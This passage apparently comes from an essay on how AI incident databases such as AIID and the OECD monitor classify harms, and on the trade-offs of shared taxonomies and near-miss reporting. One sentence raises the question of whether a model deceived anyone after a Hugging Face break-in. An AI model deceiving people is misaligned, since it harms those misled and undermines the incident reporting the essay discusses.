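AIID's founders and Sidhu and colleagues defend the use of several taxonomies. An engineer who wants to prevent another death needs to know why the ranking was wrong, while a health ministry may first want to know how many patients died. A single list for both would be either very long or too broad to help either of them. Revising it for new technology would also disrupt comparisons over time.

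Agarwal and Nene want every database to use the same fields, but they also designed a separate taxonomy for telecoms and energy networks because they thought general categories would miss important details. Wei and Heim make the related point that designers of reporting systems have different and sometimes conflicting goals.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they first seem to. Databases could record the same basic facts and still sort them in several ways. Both sides also see conflicting definitions as a problem. After an event like the Hugging Face break-in, a developer's lawyers have to determine whether the model deceived anyone for California and whether it caused serious harm for the EU, and then meet different deadlines.

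They would still have to agree on whether to include near misses. The EU requires reports only of serious incidents, while researchers at CSET have argued for mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses. Although the narrower rule saves companies and regulators work, the wider one could reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, or a harm that seems minor in each case but is serious when thousands of people experience it.

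A shared list of categories could also make a ranking look more reliable than it is. The OECD monitor's harm types, for example, do not include fraud. If 30 countries adopted them for their official statistics, fraud could not rank first in any country, and the rankings would agree on this because of the shared list rather than 30 independent findings. If each record also stated how much money the victim lost and how the deception worked, an analyst could still find the fraud cases and count them separately.
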